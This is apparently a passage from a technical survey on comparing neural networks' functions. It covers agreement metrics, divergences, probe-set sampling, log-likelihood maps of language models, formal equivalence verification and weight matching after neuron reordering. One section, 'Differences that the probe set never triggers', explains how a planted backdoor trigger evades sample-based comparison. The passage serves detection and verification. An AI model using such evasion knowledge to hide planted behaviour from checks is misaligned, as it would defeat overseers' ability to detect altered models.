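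CAPA extends an earlier measure, error consistency, by counting different wrong answers as disagreement. Error consistency records only whether each network is right or wrong, so two networks that are always wrong agree perfectly by that measure, even if they never give the same answer.

CAPA can also use the probabilities that a network assigns to the classes. In that case, c_obs is the chance that the two networks would agree if a class were drawn at random from each network's probabilities, and p̄ is the average probability that a network gives to the correct class. With this version, a low score can mean that the networks' predictions are uncertain rather than that their functions differ. For example, if a network that gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5 on every input is compared with itself, c_obs and c_exp are both 0.5, so CAPA is zero.

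Correcting for accuracy matters most when the networks differ in accuracy. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models, which suggests that their mistakes are more alike. Plain agreement could not have shown this, because it rises anyway when models are right more often.

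### Comparing scores and probabilities

Comparing only the predicted classes ignores how confident each network is. Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of outputs. In the first pair, one network gives two classes the probabilities (0.49, 0.51) and the other gives (0.51, 0.49), so they predict different classes even though their outputs are almost the same. In the second pair, the outputs are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49), so the predictions match even though one network is nearly certain and the other is almost evenly split between the classes.

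The *function-space distance* compares the outputs themselves. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, define it for two networks f and g as the root of the mean squared difference between their outputs, with the mean taken over a stated distribution of inputs. A probe set drawn from that distribution gives an estimate:

$$d(f, g) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f(x) - g(x)\rVert^2} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(x_i) - g(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

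This is also called the L² distance. It works for networks that predict quantities as well as for classifiers. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences. For the two copies in the previous section, one off by 0.002 everywhere and the other off by 1 on one input in a million, the L² distances are 0.002 and 0.001. The second copy is still closer, but by a factor of two instead of 2,000.

For a classifier, one must also choose between comparing probabilities and comparing logits, the raw scores from which the network computes them. Klabunde and colleagues cite work that used each. The choice can greatly change the measured distance. For example, if a network with ten logits uses softmax, the usual conversion, adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The distance between the two sets of logits is then √(10 × 25), or about 15.8, while the distance between the probabilities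 is zero.

If the outputs are probabilities, information theory offers other measures. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from p to q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow p with a code designed for q. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that p allows. It also depends on the order of p and q. For the second pair above, it is 0.89 bits from the confident network to the unsure one and 2.26 bits in the other direction.

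The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* removes both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds one bit. It is 0.0003 bits for the first pair and 0.27 bits for the second, so it ranks the second pair as less similar, while comparing predicted classes gives the opposite ranking. To compare two networks, we average either divergence over the probe set. Neither divergence corrects for the networks' accuracy. Goel and colleagues point out that accurate networks tend to have a low Jensen–Shannon divergence because they put most of their probability on the correct answers.

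### Which of these are metrics

Because a probe set leaves out some inputs, these measures can at best be pseudometrics on functions.

| Measure | What it needs | Pseudometric? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Predicted classes, correct answers | Yes |
| Disagreement | Predicted classes | Yes |
| Normalised disagreement | Predicted classes, correct answers | No, breaks the triangle inequality |
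| 1 − kappa | Predicted classes | No, breaks the triangle inequality |
| L² distance | Scores, probabilities or other numbers | Yes |
| Mean KL divergence | Probabilities | No, depends on the order |
| Square root of mean Jensen–Shannon divergence | Probabilities | Yes |

Disagreement obeys the triangle inequality because, if A and C differ on an input, B must differ from at least one of them there. Normalised disagreement can violate it. Suppose that on 100 inputs A is wrong on only the first ten, C is wrong on only the next ten, and B is wrong on all twenty, with the same wrong answers as A and C. A and B disagree on 10% of the inputs, the minimum possible given their error rates of 10% and 20%, so their normalised disagreement is zero. The same is true of B and C. But A and C are never wrong on the same input, so their normalised disagreement is 1, the maximum. Two networks with a score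 of zero can also disagree on the probe set, as A and B do on ten inputs.

1 − kappa also violates the triangle inequality, but less severely. Suppose there are two classes and 100 inputs, and network A predicts the rarer class only on input 1, C only on input 2, and B on both. Then 1 − kappa is about 0.34 for A and B, 0.34 for B and C, and 1.01 for A and C, which is more than the sum of the other two. Plain disagreement, reported alongside the error rates, is therefore a better measure for limiting how much a copy of a copy can differ from the original.

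Pairwise scores can also understate how much a larger group of networks varies. If ten networks are each wrong on a separate 1% of the inputs, every pair disagrees on 2% of the inputs, but at least two networks disagree on 10% of them when all ten are compared. Klabunde and colleagues call the share of inputs on which any networks in the group disagree *ambiguity*.

### How many inputs are enough

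A probe set is a sample, so the score has sampling error. If the inputs are independent random draws, the standard error of a disagreement D measured on N inputs is √(D(1 − D)/N). In the example, this is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 16%. With the error rates held fixed, a 1.1-point change in disagreement changes the normalised score by 0.055, so the true score could easily be 0.50 or 0.70 instead of 0.60.

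The formula fails if the networks agree on every input in the sample, because it then gives a standard error of zero. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreements in n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after zero disagreements in n inputs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 inputs. Showing that two networks disagree on fewer than one input in a million would take about three million inputs without a disagreement.

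Estimating the L² distance often takes fewer inputs than estimating the disagreement rate, because every input adds information about the distance, not only the few on which the predictions differ. In experiments with an image classifier, Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were generally enough to estimate the distance to within a few percent. They needed more to estimate the distance between the network early in training and the same network at its starting weights. Estimating a disagreement rate of 14% with a standard error of 3% of that rate would take nearly 7,000 inputs.

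### The choice of inputs is part of the measure

More inputs reduce sampling error, but they don't correct for inputs of the wrong kind. A disagreement rate, such as 14%, is incomplete without a description of the inputs it was measured on.

Training data are usually a poor choice of inputs. Benjamin and colleagues trained a network from three random starting points on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. All three runs classified the training images perfectly, so they never disagreed on them. On new images they were right only about half the time, so they could have disagreed on anywhere from zero to 100% of them. On separate validation images, the functions did diverge late in training.

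Researchers usually compare networks on held-out test data from the same source as the training data, which is sensible if the networks will face similar inputs in use. But networks that are very similar on one set of inputs may differ on another. Suppose two classifiers for a car's camera disagree on 1% of daytime images and 30% of night-time images. They will disagree on 2.45% of a test set with 5% night-time images, and on 15.5% of one with 50%. Both figures are correct, but reporting the daytime and night-time rates separately would be more useful.

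One can also construct inputs to expose differences. Klabunde and colleagues describe ModelDiff, a measure by Li and colleagues that alters each input just enough to steer one network away from the correct answer. It records how much each network's output changes and compares the two patterns of change. The altered inputs are made using only one of the networks, so swapping the networks can change the score.

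### Probing with random noise

An investigator who suspects that a company has copied a network may not have the training data or even know what the network is for. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes tested whether random numbers could be used as inputs instead.

Researchers collected 56,355 classifiers from GitHub and grouped them by the shapes of their inputs and outputs. They then trained reference networks on five known datasets, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and measurements of iris flowers, and compared them with the GitHub networks of compatible shape. To determine whether a GitHub network performed the same task as a reference network, they ran it on the real test data. They counted accuracy above 65% as the same task and below 50% as a different one, and left out the 16 cases in between. Finally, they fed both networks 20,000 inputs of random values between −1 and 1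 and checked whether the similarity of the outputs predicted whether the tasks were the same.

They made 1,037 comparisons with each of three measures. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two networks rank the inputs for each class. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted combinations of the two networks' outputs that correlate most strongly. Overlap is the share of inputs on which the networks' predictions match, which equals one minus disagreement.

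| Measure | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 99% | 91% | 94% |
| CCA | 96% | 85% | 83% |
| Overlap | 99% | 76% | 76% |

Precision is the share of pairs flagged as similar that did the same task, and recall is the share of same-task pairs that the measure flagged.

Farmahinifarahani and Lopes measured overlap on noise generated so that the reference network's labels were balanced across classes. On plain noise, one digit classifier output "5" far more often than any other label and almost never "0" or "8", so agreement depended largely on which labels two networks happened to output most often. Their algorithm repeatedly changes 5% of the values in an input, and keeps the result only if the reference network gives it the label that is rarest so far and the network's output is not too close to an earlier one. With ten balanced classes, a network with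 an unrelated function should match the reference about 10% of the time.

These results suggest that noise inputs can help find networks that do the same task, but they don't show that noise can measure how close two functions are. The thresholds for counting two networks as similar were low, at a Spearman correlation of 0.2 or an overlap of 18% for ten classes. Networks can also score high without sharing a task. In a group of 34 networks of unknown purpose, Spearman correlation matched seven to a network that predicts which telephone customers will leave. Three of the seven did the same task, but the other four recognised distress in people.

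The method also failed when the architectures were very different. With a convolutional digit classifier as the reference, Spearman correlation and CCA found none of the networks that did the same task, almost all of which were not convolutional, while Overlap found 12. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes also compared a simple network that was 98.16% accurate on digits with a convolutional one that was 99.18% accurate. Given their error rates, the two can disagree on at most 2.7% of the test digits, but Spearman correlation and CCA both rated them dissimilar on noise. A network's outputs on noise seem to depend heavily on its architecture and to change little when it is trained on digits.

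### Language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Methods for comparing classifiers therefore also apply to two language models with the same set of tokens. The *per-token KL divergence* is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged over all positions in a fixed text.

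Comparing next-token probabilities doesn't work directly for models that split text into different tokens. One alternative is to compare the probabilities of whole texts, which are calculated for each model by multiplying its token probabilities. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over texts is an average over texts that one of them generates. Estimating it directly for every pair of models therefore means generating text with each model and scoring it with all the others, and 1,018 models would make over half a million pairs.

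Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, found a way to process each model only once. They run model i on N fixed texts and record the logarithm of the probability it gives to each, its *log-likelihood vector*:

$$\ell_i = \big(\log p_i(x_1), \dots, \log p_i(x_N)\big)$$

They subtract each model's average from its vector, and then subtract from each text's entries the average over all models. The result is a set of coordinates qᵢ for each model, and the squared distance between two models is approximately proportional to the KL divergence:

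$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_j) \approx \mathrm{Var}\big(\log p_i(x) - \log p_j(x)\big) \approx \frac{\lVert q_i - q_j\rVert^2}{N}$$

It may seem strange that a variance can stand in for a KL divergence, which is an average. The reason is that probabilities add up to 1. Let d(x) be log pᵢ(x) − log pⱼ(x), and average over texts from model i. The average of e^(−d) is then the sum of pⱼ over all texts, which is 1, so its logarithm is zero. Expanding that logarithm gives

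$$0 = -\mathbb{E}[d] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(d) - \dots$$

The average of d is the KL divergence, which is about half the variance of d when the models are close enough for the remaining terms to be small. The method also uses the fixed texts in place of texts from model i, which is reasonable only if both models approximate the source of the fixed texts well.

Oyama and colleagues used 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. A model with seven billion weights took about ten minutes to process them on one graphics card. To check the approximation, they computed the exact per-token divergences between two versions of Llama 2, Meta's language model. Across the texts, these had a correlation of 0.89 with squared distances from a per-token version of the method. A test on 287 models gave 0.90, but it is weaker evidence because it compared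 the distances with another estimate rather than the true divergence. A high correlation doesn't show that the absolute values are right, and Oyama and colleagues say that the per-token version tends to overestimate.

Dividing the divergence by the length of the text gives a value in bits per byte, which can be compared across texts. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured typical values. Small models that differ only in their seed are about 0.12 bits per byte apart, while the median for random pairs of models is 2.2. Kishino and colleagues estimate the information in the text itself at roughly 0.71 bits per byte. The approximation is poorly justified for models 2.2 bits per byte apart because they are not close, so such large values are probably safer to treat as a ranking.

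The sampling error is small by comparison. For the models with different seeds, the standard error was about 0.002 bits per byte. When Kishino and colleagues drew a new set of 10,000 passages from the Pile, the divergences between saved versions of one model correlated at 0.99 with those measured on the original passages. They did not test texts of a different kind. Even with 10,000 texts, a few strange ones can distort an average of squares, and the researchers removed 300 of the original passages whose log-likelihoods jumped erratically between saved versions. The worst was a meaningless string of repeated symbols.

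As with images, the choice of texts determines which differences between models affect the result. Adding more code to the collection reveals finer differences between coding models. Texts to which all models assign similar probabilities do little to distinguish them, and *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing texts by how much the models' log-likelihoods vary can reduce the computation the method needs.

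People mostly use language models to answer prompts rather than to continue passages from the Pile. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) adapt the method to this case in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. For each model, they record log p(y | x), the log-probability of a response y given a prompt x, on a fixed set of prompt-response pairs. The squared distance between two models' vectors of log-probabilities then approximates the KL divergence between their distributions of answers, averaged over the prompts. They mapped 552 models this way.

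The same model can also appear on the map several times, once for each way of wording the prompts. Adding "Let's think step by step" to every prompt moved the models in a consistent direction, and so did repeating the prompt. Doing both moved them by roughly the sum of the two shifts. The wording of the prompts is part of the probe set, so a comparison of two models should use the same wording for both.

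A second version subtracts log p(y), the log-probability of the response without the prompt, to isolate how much the prompt helps predict the response. This can make the effect of training data easier to see. After developers trained one model further on a dataset called Tulu 3, the average gain in log-probability from including the prompt rose from 78 to 112 on that dataset but fell from 50 to 47 on another.

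### Differences that the probe set never triggers

A difference that the probe set never triggers adds nothing to any of these scores, so a backdoor can easily go unnoticed.

Suppose a copy of an image classifier behaves exactly like the original unless 30 particular pixels are all white. Ordinary test photographs may never contain that pattern. In random images whose pixels are black or white with equal probability, it appears about once in 2³⁰ images, or roughly one in a billion. After 10,000 test images without a disagreement, the 3/n rule correctly gives 95% confidence that the networks differ on fewer than 0.03% of images from the same distribution. But if someone planted this difference, they can put the pattern into any image they like, so its frequency in the test data doesn't measure the risk. Ruling out such a difference requires a bound that holds for every input.

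## Proving a bound on the difference for every input

A proof about every input has to specify which inputs it covers. Verification tools usually take a region X with simple boundaries, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most three grey levels in each pixel. For a photograph with 784 pixels, that region can contain more than 10⁶⁶² images, which is too many to test one at a time.

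Two networks f and g are *ε-equivalent* on X if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in X:

$$\lVert f(x) - g(x)\rVert < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

The difference is often measured by the largest gap on any single output. The networks are *top-1 equivalent* on X if they choose the same class for every input in X.

Neither property implies the other, since nearly equal scores can give different classes, and doubling every score leaves the class unchanged.

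ε-equivalence holds exactly when ε is above

$$d_X(f, g) = \max_{x \in X} \lVert f(x) - g(x)\rVert,$$

which is the worst-case distance between the networks on X. It obeys the triangle inequality and is zero exactly when the networks agree throughout X. A proof with ε = 0.05 shows that this distance is below 0.05. If a search finds an input where the outputs differ by 0.03, the distance is at least 0.03. Proofs and searches together therefore bracket a number that neither may find exactly.

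### Average against worst case

Of the two copies compared earlier, one was off by 0.002 on every input and the other by 1 on one input in a million. The second is closer to the original on average, but its worst-case distance is 500 times larger. Such rare differences are easy to build into a ReLU network. If the network takes a single number as input, three extra neurons with large weights can add a narrow spike to its function. If the spike covers one input in a million, a probe set of 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing it.

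The worst-case distance has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how rare a large difference is. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) give the example of two compressed networks that both fail an ε-equivalence test, one on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. They propose requiring a difference of at most ε on at least a share γ of the region's volume. With γ = 99.99%, a network with such a spike would pass however small ε is. Passing it is sensible if the spike is an accident, but not if someone put it there on purpose.

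### Bounding the difference directly

Subtracting the range of one network's outputs over X from the range of the other's gives a bound, but it can be much looser than necessary because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Their ranges are −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges gives −4.1 to 4.1, although the functions never differ by more than 0.1 at the same x.

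*Differential verification* avoids this by pushing the region through both networks together and bounding the difference at each pair of corresponding neurons. Suppose a neuron has the value h_f in one network and h_g in the other, and its outgoing connection has the weights w_f and w_g. The difference that it passes on is

$$w_f h_f - w_g h_g = w_f\,(h_f - h_g) + (w_f - w_g)\,h_g.$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the differing weights. Summing both terms over all incoming connections, and adding any difference in bias, bounds the difference between the total inputs to the next pair of neurons. The ReLU then either leaves this difference unchanged or moves it toward zero.

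Suppose a hidden neuron receives a total input of 2.1x in f and 2x in g, and its outgoing weight is 3 in f and 2.9 in g. The rule bounds the output difference by 3 × [−0.1, 0.1] + 0.1 × [0, 2] = [−0.3, 0.5].

| Difference between f and g | Subtracting separate ranges | Bounding the difference | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | −4.1 to 4.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| After the ReLU | −2 to 2.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
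| At the output | −5.8 to 6.3 | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

This is enough to prove ε-equivalence for ε = 0.6, but separate ranges don't come close.

The remaining looseness comes from the ReLU, which is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the tool checks some individual inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it splits the region and repeats these steps on each part. Splitting the example at x = 0 makes the bound exact. Both neurons are off when x is negative, so the difference is zero, and both are on when x is positive, so the difference ranges from 0 to 0.5.

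When there are many inputs, the tool must also choose which one to split. Paulsen and colleagues give the example ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂), with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Simple interval arithmetic gives a range of 4 to 17. Splitting x₁ doesn't help, because its neuron is always on, but splitting x₂ at zero gives the true range of 5 to 16. ReluDiff estimates how strongly each input affects the difference between the networks, multiplies that by the width of the input's range, and splits the input with the largest product.

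Paulsen and colleagues also tried to prove that a network was equivalent to itself. ReluDiff did this in under a second, since every difference is zero from the start. ReluVal, a verifier designed for single networks, had not finished after several hours on a merged version of the two copies.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) improves the bounds with *zonotopes*, which describe each neuron's value as a linear formula in variables that each range from −1 to 1. Their tool, VeryDiff, uses the same variables for both networks and for the difference, so it keeps track of more of what the networks have in common. In one test on digit classifiers, bounding the difference directly raised the number of ε-equivalence proofs from 23 to 352, out of 701 attempts.

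These bounds depend on the order of the hidden neurons, even though the worst-case distance does not. In the worked example of Godfrey and colleagues, two equivalent networks have their hidden neurons in opposite orders. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, pairing the neurons by position and applying the rule above shows only that the difference in the first output is between −9 and 9. Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting gives −3 to 3. The true difference is zero, which a single pass would prove if we reordered the neurons first. Differential verification therefore suits a network and its compressed copy much better than two networks trained from different seeds.

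### How hard the proofs are

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* shows that proving ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete because finding a violation is NP-complete. Teuber and colleagues prove the same two results for top-1 equivalence. They start from the known problem of deciding whether any input makes a single network's outputs satisfy given constraints, and build two networks that choose different classes for exactly the inputs that satisfy those constraints.

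Better bounds can greatly reduce the number of splits, although they don't make the worst case easier. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. For one of its properties, ReluVal had to check over 66 million subregions and ReluDiff only about 66,000.

A failed proof can also be useful if it produces a counterexample. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) uses counterexamples to decide how many bits to keep for the weights in each layer of a network. A search proposes a compressed network, and a verifier looks for an input that the compressed and original networks classify differently. The next proposal must match the original on that input, and the process repeats until the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

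### Requiring agreement only where the first network is confident

Bounding the difference helps much less with proving top-1 equivalence. Suppose f scores class 1 only just above class 2, and the gap between the two scores differs by at most 0.3 between the networks. In g, class 2 could be ahead by almost 0.3, so the bound doesn't determine which class g chooses. Teuber and colleagues found that computing the difference bounds slightly reduced the number of top-1 proofs, from 895 to 885 in one set of tests, because it took time without helping.

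They therefore propose *δ-top-1 equivalence*, which requires g to choose the same class as f only where f gives its chosen class a probability of at least δ. If f uses softmax to turn scores into probabilities, the score of its chosen class must then exceed every other score by at least

$$t = \ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

For δ = 0.9, t is about 2.2. If every gap between two scores differs by less than 2.2 between the networks, g chooses the same class as f wherever f is at least 90% confident. If every score differs by less than 1, every gap differs by less than 2, so the networks agree wherever f is at least 88.1% confident.

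With two classes, the condition on the gap is equivalent to the condition on confidence, but with more classes it is looser. For five classes and δ = 0.9, it admits some inputs where f is only 69% confident, so the tool may report a violation at an input that fails the confidence condition. Finding a genuine violation remains NP-hard.

Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The networks had 16 inputs and at most 160 hidden neurons, and the regions extended up to three standard deviations from the average in every input. In 1,600 comparisons with pruned and retrained copies, VeryDiff proved δ-top-1 equivalence 77 times and found counterexamples 1,427 times. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved equivalence 18 times. The large number of counterexamples is unsurprising because some of the pruned networks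 had lost about half their accuracy.

This guarantee covers much larger regions than usual, but it doesn't apply to inputs where f is unsure. If δ is very high, that could be nearly all inputs. The guarantee also relies on f's confidence being meaningful, which Teuber and colleagues consider reasonable because the user already trusts f.

### Networks and regions within reach

The table shows results for classifiers of handwritten digits, with ε = 1. ReluDiff compared networks to copies whose weights had 16 bits instead of 32, and VeryDiff compared a network to a copy with 5% of its neurons removed.

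| Tool | Hidden neurons | Input region | Proofs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff | 1,024 | Every pixel within 3 grey levels | 100 of 100 | 78 seconds in total |
| ReluDiff | 4,096 | Every pixel within 3 grey levels | 22 of 100 | 39 hours in total |
| ReluDiff | 4,096 | 3 pixels free, the rest fixed | 100 of 100 | 5 minutes in total |
| VeryDiff | 200 | Every pixel within 3 to 6 grey levels, or 15 to 24 pixels free | 352 of 701 | Limit of 2 minutes each |

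In the 39-hour test, the 22 successful proofs averaged about a minute each, and the 78 attempts that reached the 30-minute limit took nearly all the remaining time. A tolerance of 1 is also fairly coarse, since scores in the ReluDiff tests typically ranged from −10 to 10. ReluDiff checked the score of only one digit.

SimCert was applied to a larger network, an image classifier with 10,240 hidden neurons, but only 30 randomly chosen pixels were allowed to vary. For a copy with 5% pruned and ε = 0.075, the worst-case method certified changes of up to 0.31 in each of those pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Requiring the bound to hold for only 99.99% of the inputs raised this by about 20%, to 0.37.

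These regions are unlikely to contain the trigger from the earlier backdoor example, which was 30 particular white pixels. Images within a few grey levels of an ordinary photograph don't contain it, and a region with 30 free pixels would contain it only if those were the trigger's 30 pixels.

Rounding errors also make the networks that computers run differ from the ones in the proofs. Teuber and colleagues note that available equivalence verifiers, including theirs, do not rigorously account for these errors. This matters most when ε is very small.

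Several papers apply the same ideas to related problems. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a version that can run on encrypted data because its activation functions are polynomials. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compare runs of a single network on different inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for a small part of a network, called a circuit, whose output provably stays within a tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a region.

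### What this means for large models

The network in the SimCert test has about 23 million weights. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized language model, has roughly 350 times as many, and a useful guarantee would have to cover a vast range of prompts instead of small changes to one image. Useful worst-case bounds on the difference between two language models with different weights therefore seem a long way off.

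Rounding errors give some idea of the difficulty. *TAO* (2025) found that theoretical worst-case bounds on the rounding error of individual operations in Qwen3-8B were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, about 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured errors. A bound for the whole model would also have to allow for these errors building up across its layers.

Formal checks on large models can succeed when the question is narrower. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether a model's implementations in different software frameworks are equivalent. This can catch a programming error, but it doesn't measure how far fine-tuning has changed a model's function.

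Another option is to accept a statistical guarantee. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates language models to weighted automata, which are simpler models that also assign numbers to sequences. It gives a test of whether two weighted automata define the same probability distribution, up to a tolerance. Like a probe set, a statistical test can miss rare differences.

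## Comparing weights after matching neurons

We can compare weights without a sample of inputs, even for networks far too large for the proofs in the previous section. But the straight-line distance between two lists of weights is not very informative until we remove the effects of reordering and rescaling. For reordering, we can take the smallest distance over all orders of the neurons in a layer. This minimum exists because there are finitely many orders, but the order that achieves it is difficult to find.

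### Pairing the neurons of one layer

Let A and B be networks with one hidden layer of n neurons each. If we pair neuron i of A with neuron j of B, the pair adds

$$c_{ij} = \lVert w_i - w'_j\rVert^2 + (b_i - b'_j)^2 + \lVert v_i - v'_j\rVert^2$$

to the squared distance between the networks. Here w, b and v are a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and the primes mark those of B. The best reordering is the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. Finding it is the *assignment problem*, which a manager also faces when giving each of n workers a different job.

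Repeatedly taking the cheapest remaining pair can go wrong. Suppose the costs are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| A2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| A3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Repeatedly choosing the remaining pair with the smallest mismatch matches A1 with B1 (1), then A3 with B3 (5), which leaves A2 with B2 (6), for a total of 12. Matching A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives a total of only 9.

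The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best pairing without trying all n! of them. Every pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and each column, so subtracting a number from a whole row or column lowers the total of every pairing by the same amount. The best pairing therefore stays the best. In the example, we subtract the smallest entry of each row (1, 2 and 5), and then the smallest remaining entry of each column (0, 1 and 0):

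| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| A3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

No entry in this table is negative, so no pairing can total less than zero. The pairing that originally totaled 9 now totals zero, which proves it is the best. If no pairing consists only of zeros, the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until one does. The number of steps grows roughly as n³, which is manageable for a layer with thousands of neurons.

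### Matching several hidden layers at once

With two or more hidden layers, some weights connect one hidden neuron to another. How well two neurons in the first hidden layer match then depends on how we pair those in the second, and vice versa. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proves that finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one.

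The approximate method picks one hidden layer of B, holds the neuron order in all the other layers fixed, and solves the resulting assignment problem exactly. It repeats this with other layers until no layer changes. The distance never rises, so the process always ends, usually within seconds or a few minutes.

The method can get stuck and return a nonzero distance for two equivalent networks. Suppose a network has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons, and one output. The input connects to the first hidden layer with weights 0.1 and 0.2, and the second hidden layer connects to the output with the same two weights. Between the hidden layers, each neuron connects only to its counterpart, with weight 1. If we swap the neurons in both hidden layers, the weights of 1 end up where they were, so the swapped copy is only 0.2 away from the original. Swapping both layers back would reduce the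 distance to zero, but swapping just one would put the weights of 1 in the wrong places and raise the distance to about 2. Because the algorithm reorders one layer at a time, it leaves both layers unchanged and returns 0.2.

The distance the matching algorithm finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. A small distance shows that a good match exists, but a large one may only mean that the search missed a good match. The distance can also depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the layers, so it need not satisfy the triangle inequality.

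Ainsworth and colleagues tested two other ways to match neurons. One pairs neurons that respond alike to the same data. The other searches for the neuron order that gives the lowest error when the two networks' weights are averaged. This second method gave the best results but took far more computation.

*PLeaS* (2024) combines reordering neurons with least squares to merge networks. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a shift from solving a new matching problem for every pair of networks to training a model that predicts the match. *Model Merging* (2026) studies matching more than two networks at once. This is a separate problem because combining the best matches from network A to B and from B to C may not give the best match from A to C.

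*DeepWeightFlow* (2026) matches each network's neurons to those of a single reference network before using the weights to train a generator of new networks. Matching to a reference would also reduce the computation needed to compare a large collection. For 1,000 networks, it takes about 1,000 matches instead of the 499,500 needed to match every pair. However, even if two networks each match the reference well, their neurons may not be in the best order for comparing them with each other, so the measured distance between them can be too large.

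### Transformers have more symmetries

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, represents each token as a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it. Some are feed-forward layers, whose neurons we can reorder as before. Others consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) describes the additional symmetries. We can reorder the heads in a layer because the layer sums their outputs. Within a head, the query and key matrices determine how much each token attends to the others, but only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, leaves this product unchanged. The same kind of replacement works for the value and output matrices, which determine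 what information the head passes on. Once the learned scales of the normalisation steps have been moved into neighbouring weights, we can also rotate the whole residual stream, provided that we adjust every layer's weights to compensate.

To match two transformers by their weights, Theus and colleagues find the best rotation with a standard matrix formula. They then match the heads by solving an assignment problem that minimizes the total difference between the products, so they never have to choose M. Li and Shen (2026) point out in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that some ways of encoding token positions restrict which matrices M preserve the function.

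### Why minimising over scale fails

Scaling can't be handled like reordering, by taking the smallest distance over all rescalings of both networks, because rescaling can bring the weights of two networks arbitrarily close even when their functions differ. For example, the function of the one-neuron network v·ReLU(ux), where u is positive, depends only on the product uv. A network with product 1 can have weights (u, v) = (t, 1/t) for any positive t, and one with product 2 can have (t, 2/t). The distance between them is 1/t, which is 0.001 when t is 1,000 and approaches zero as t grows, although the second function is always double the first.

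Larger networks have the same problem. Consider two networks with the same architecture, which has one hidden layer and a single output. If their outgoing weights are positive and their output biases are equal, we can rescale every hidden neuron so that its outgoing weight is t. The two networks then have identical outgoing weights, and their incoming weights and hidden biases shrink towards zero as t grows, so the distance approaches zero whatever the networks compute.

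Reordering neurons is safe because applying the same reordering to both networks doesn't change the distance between their weights, whereas applying the same rescaling to both can increase or decrease it.

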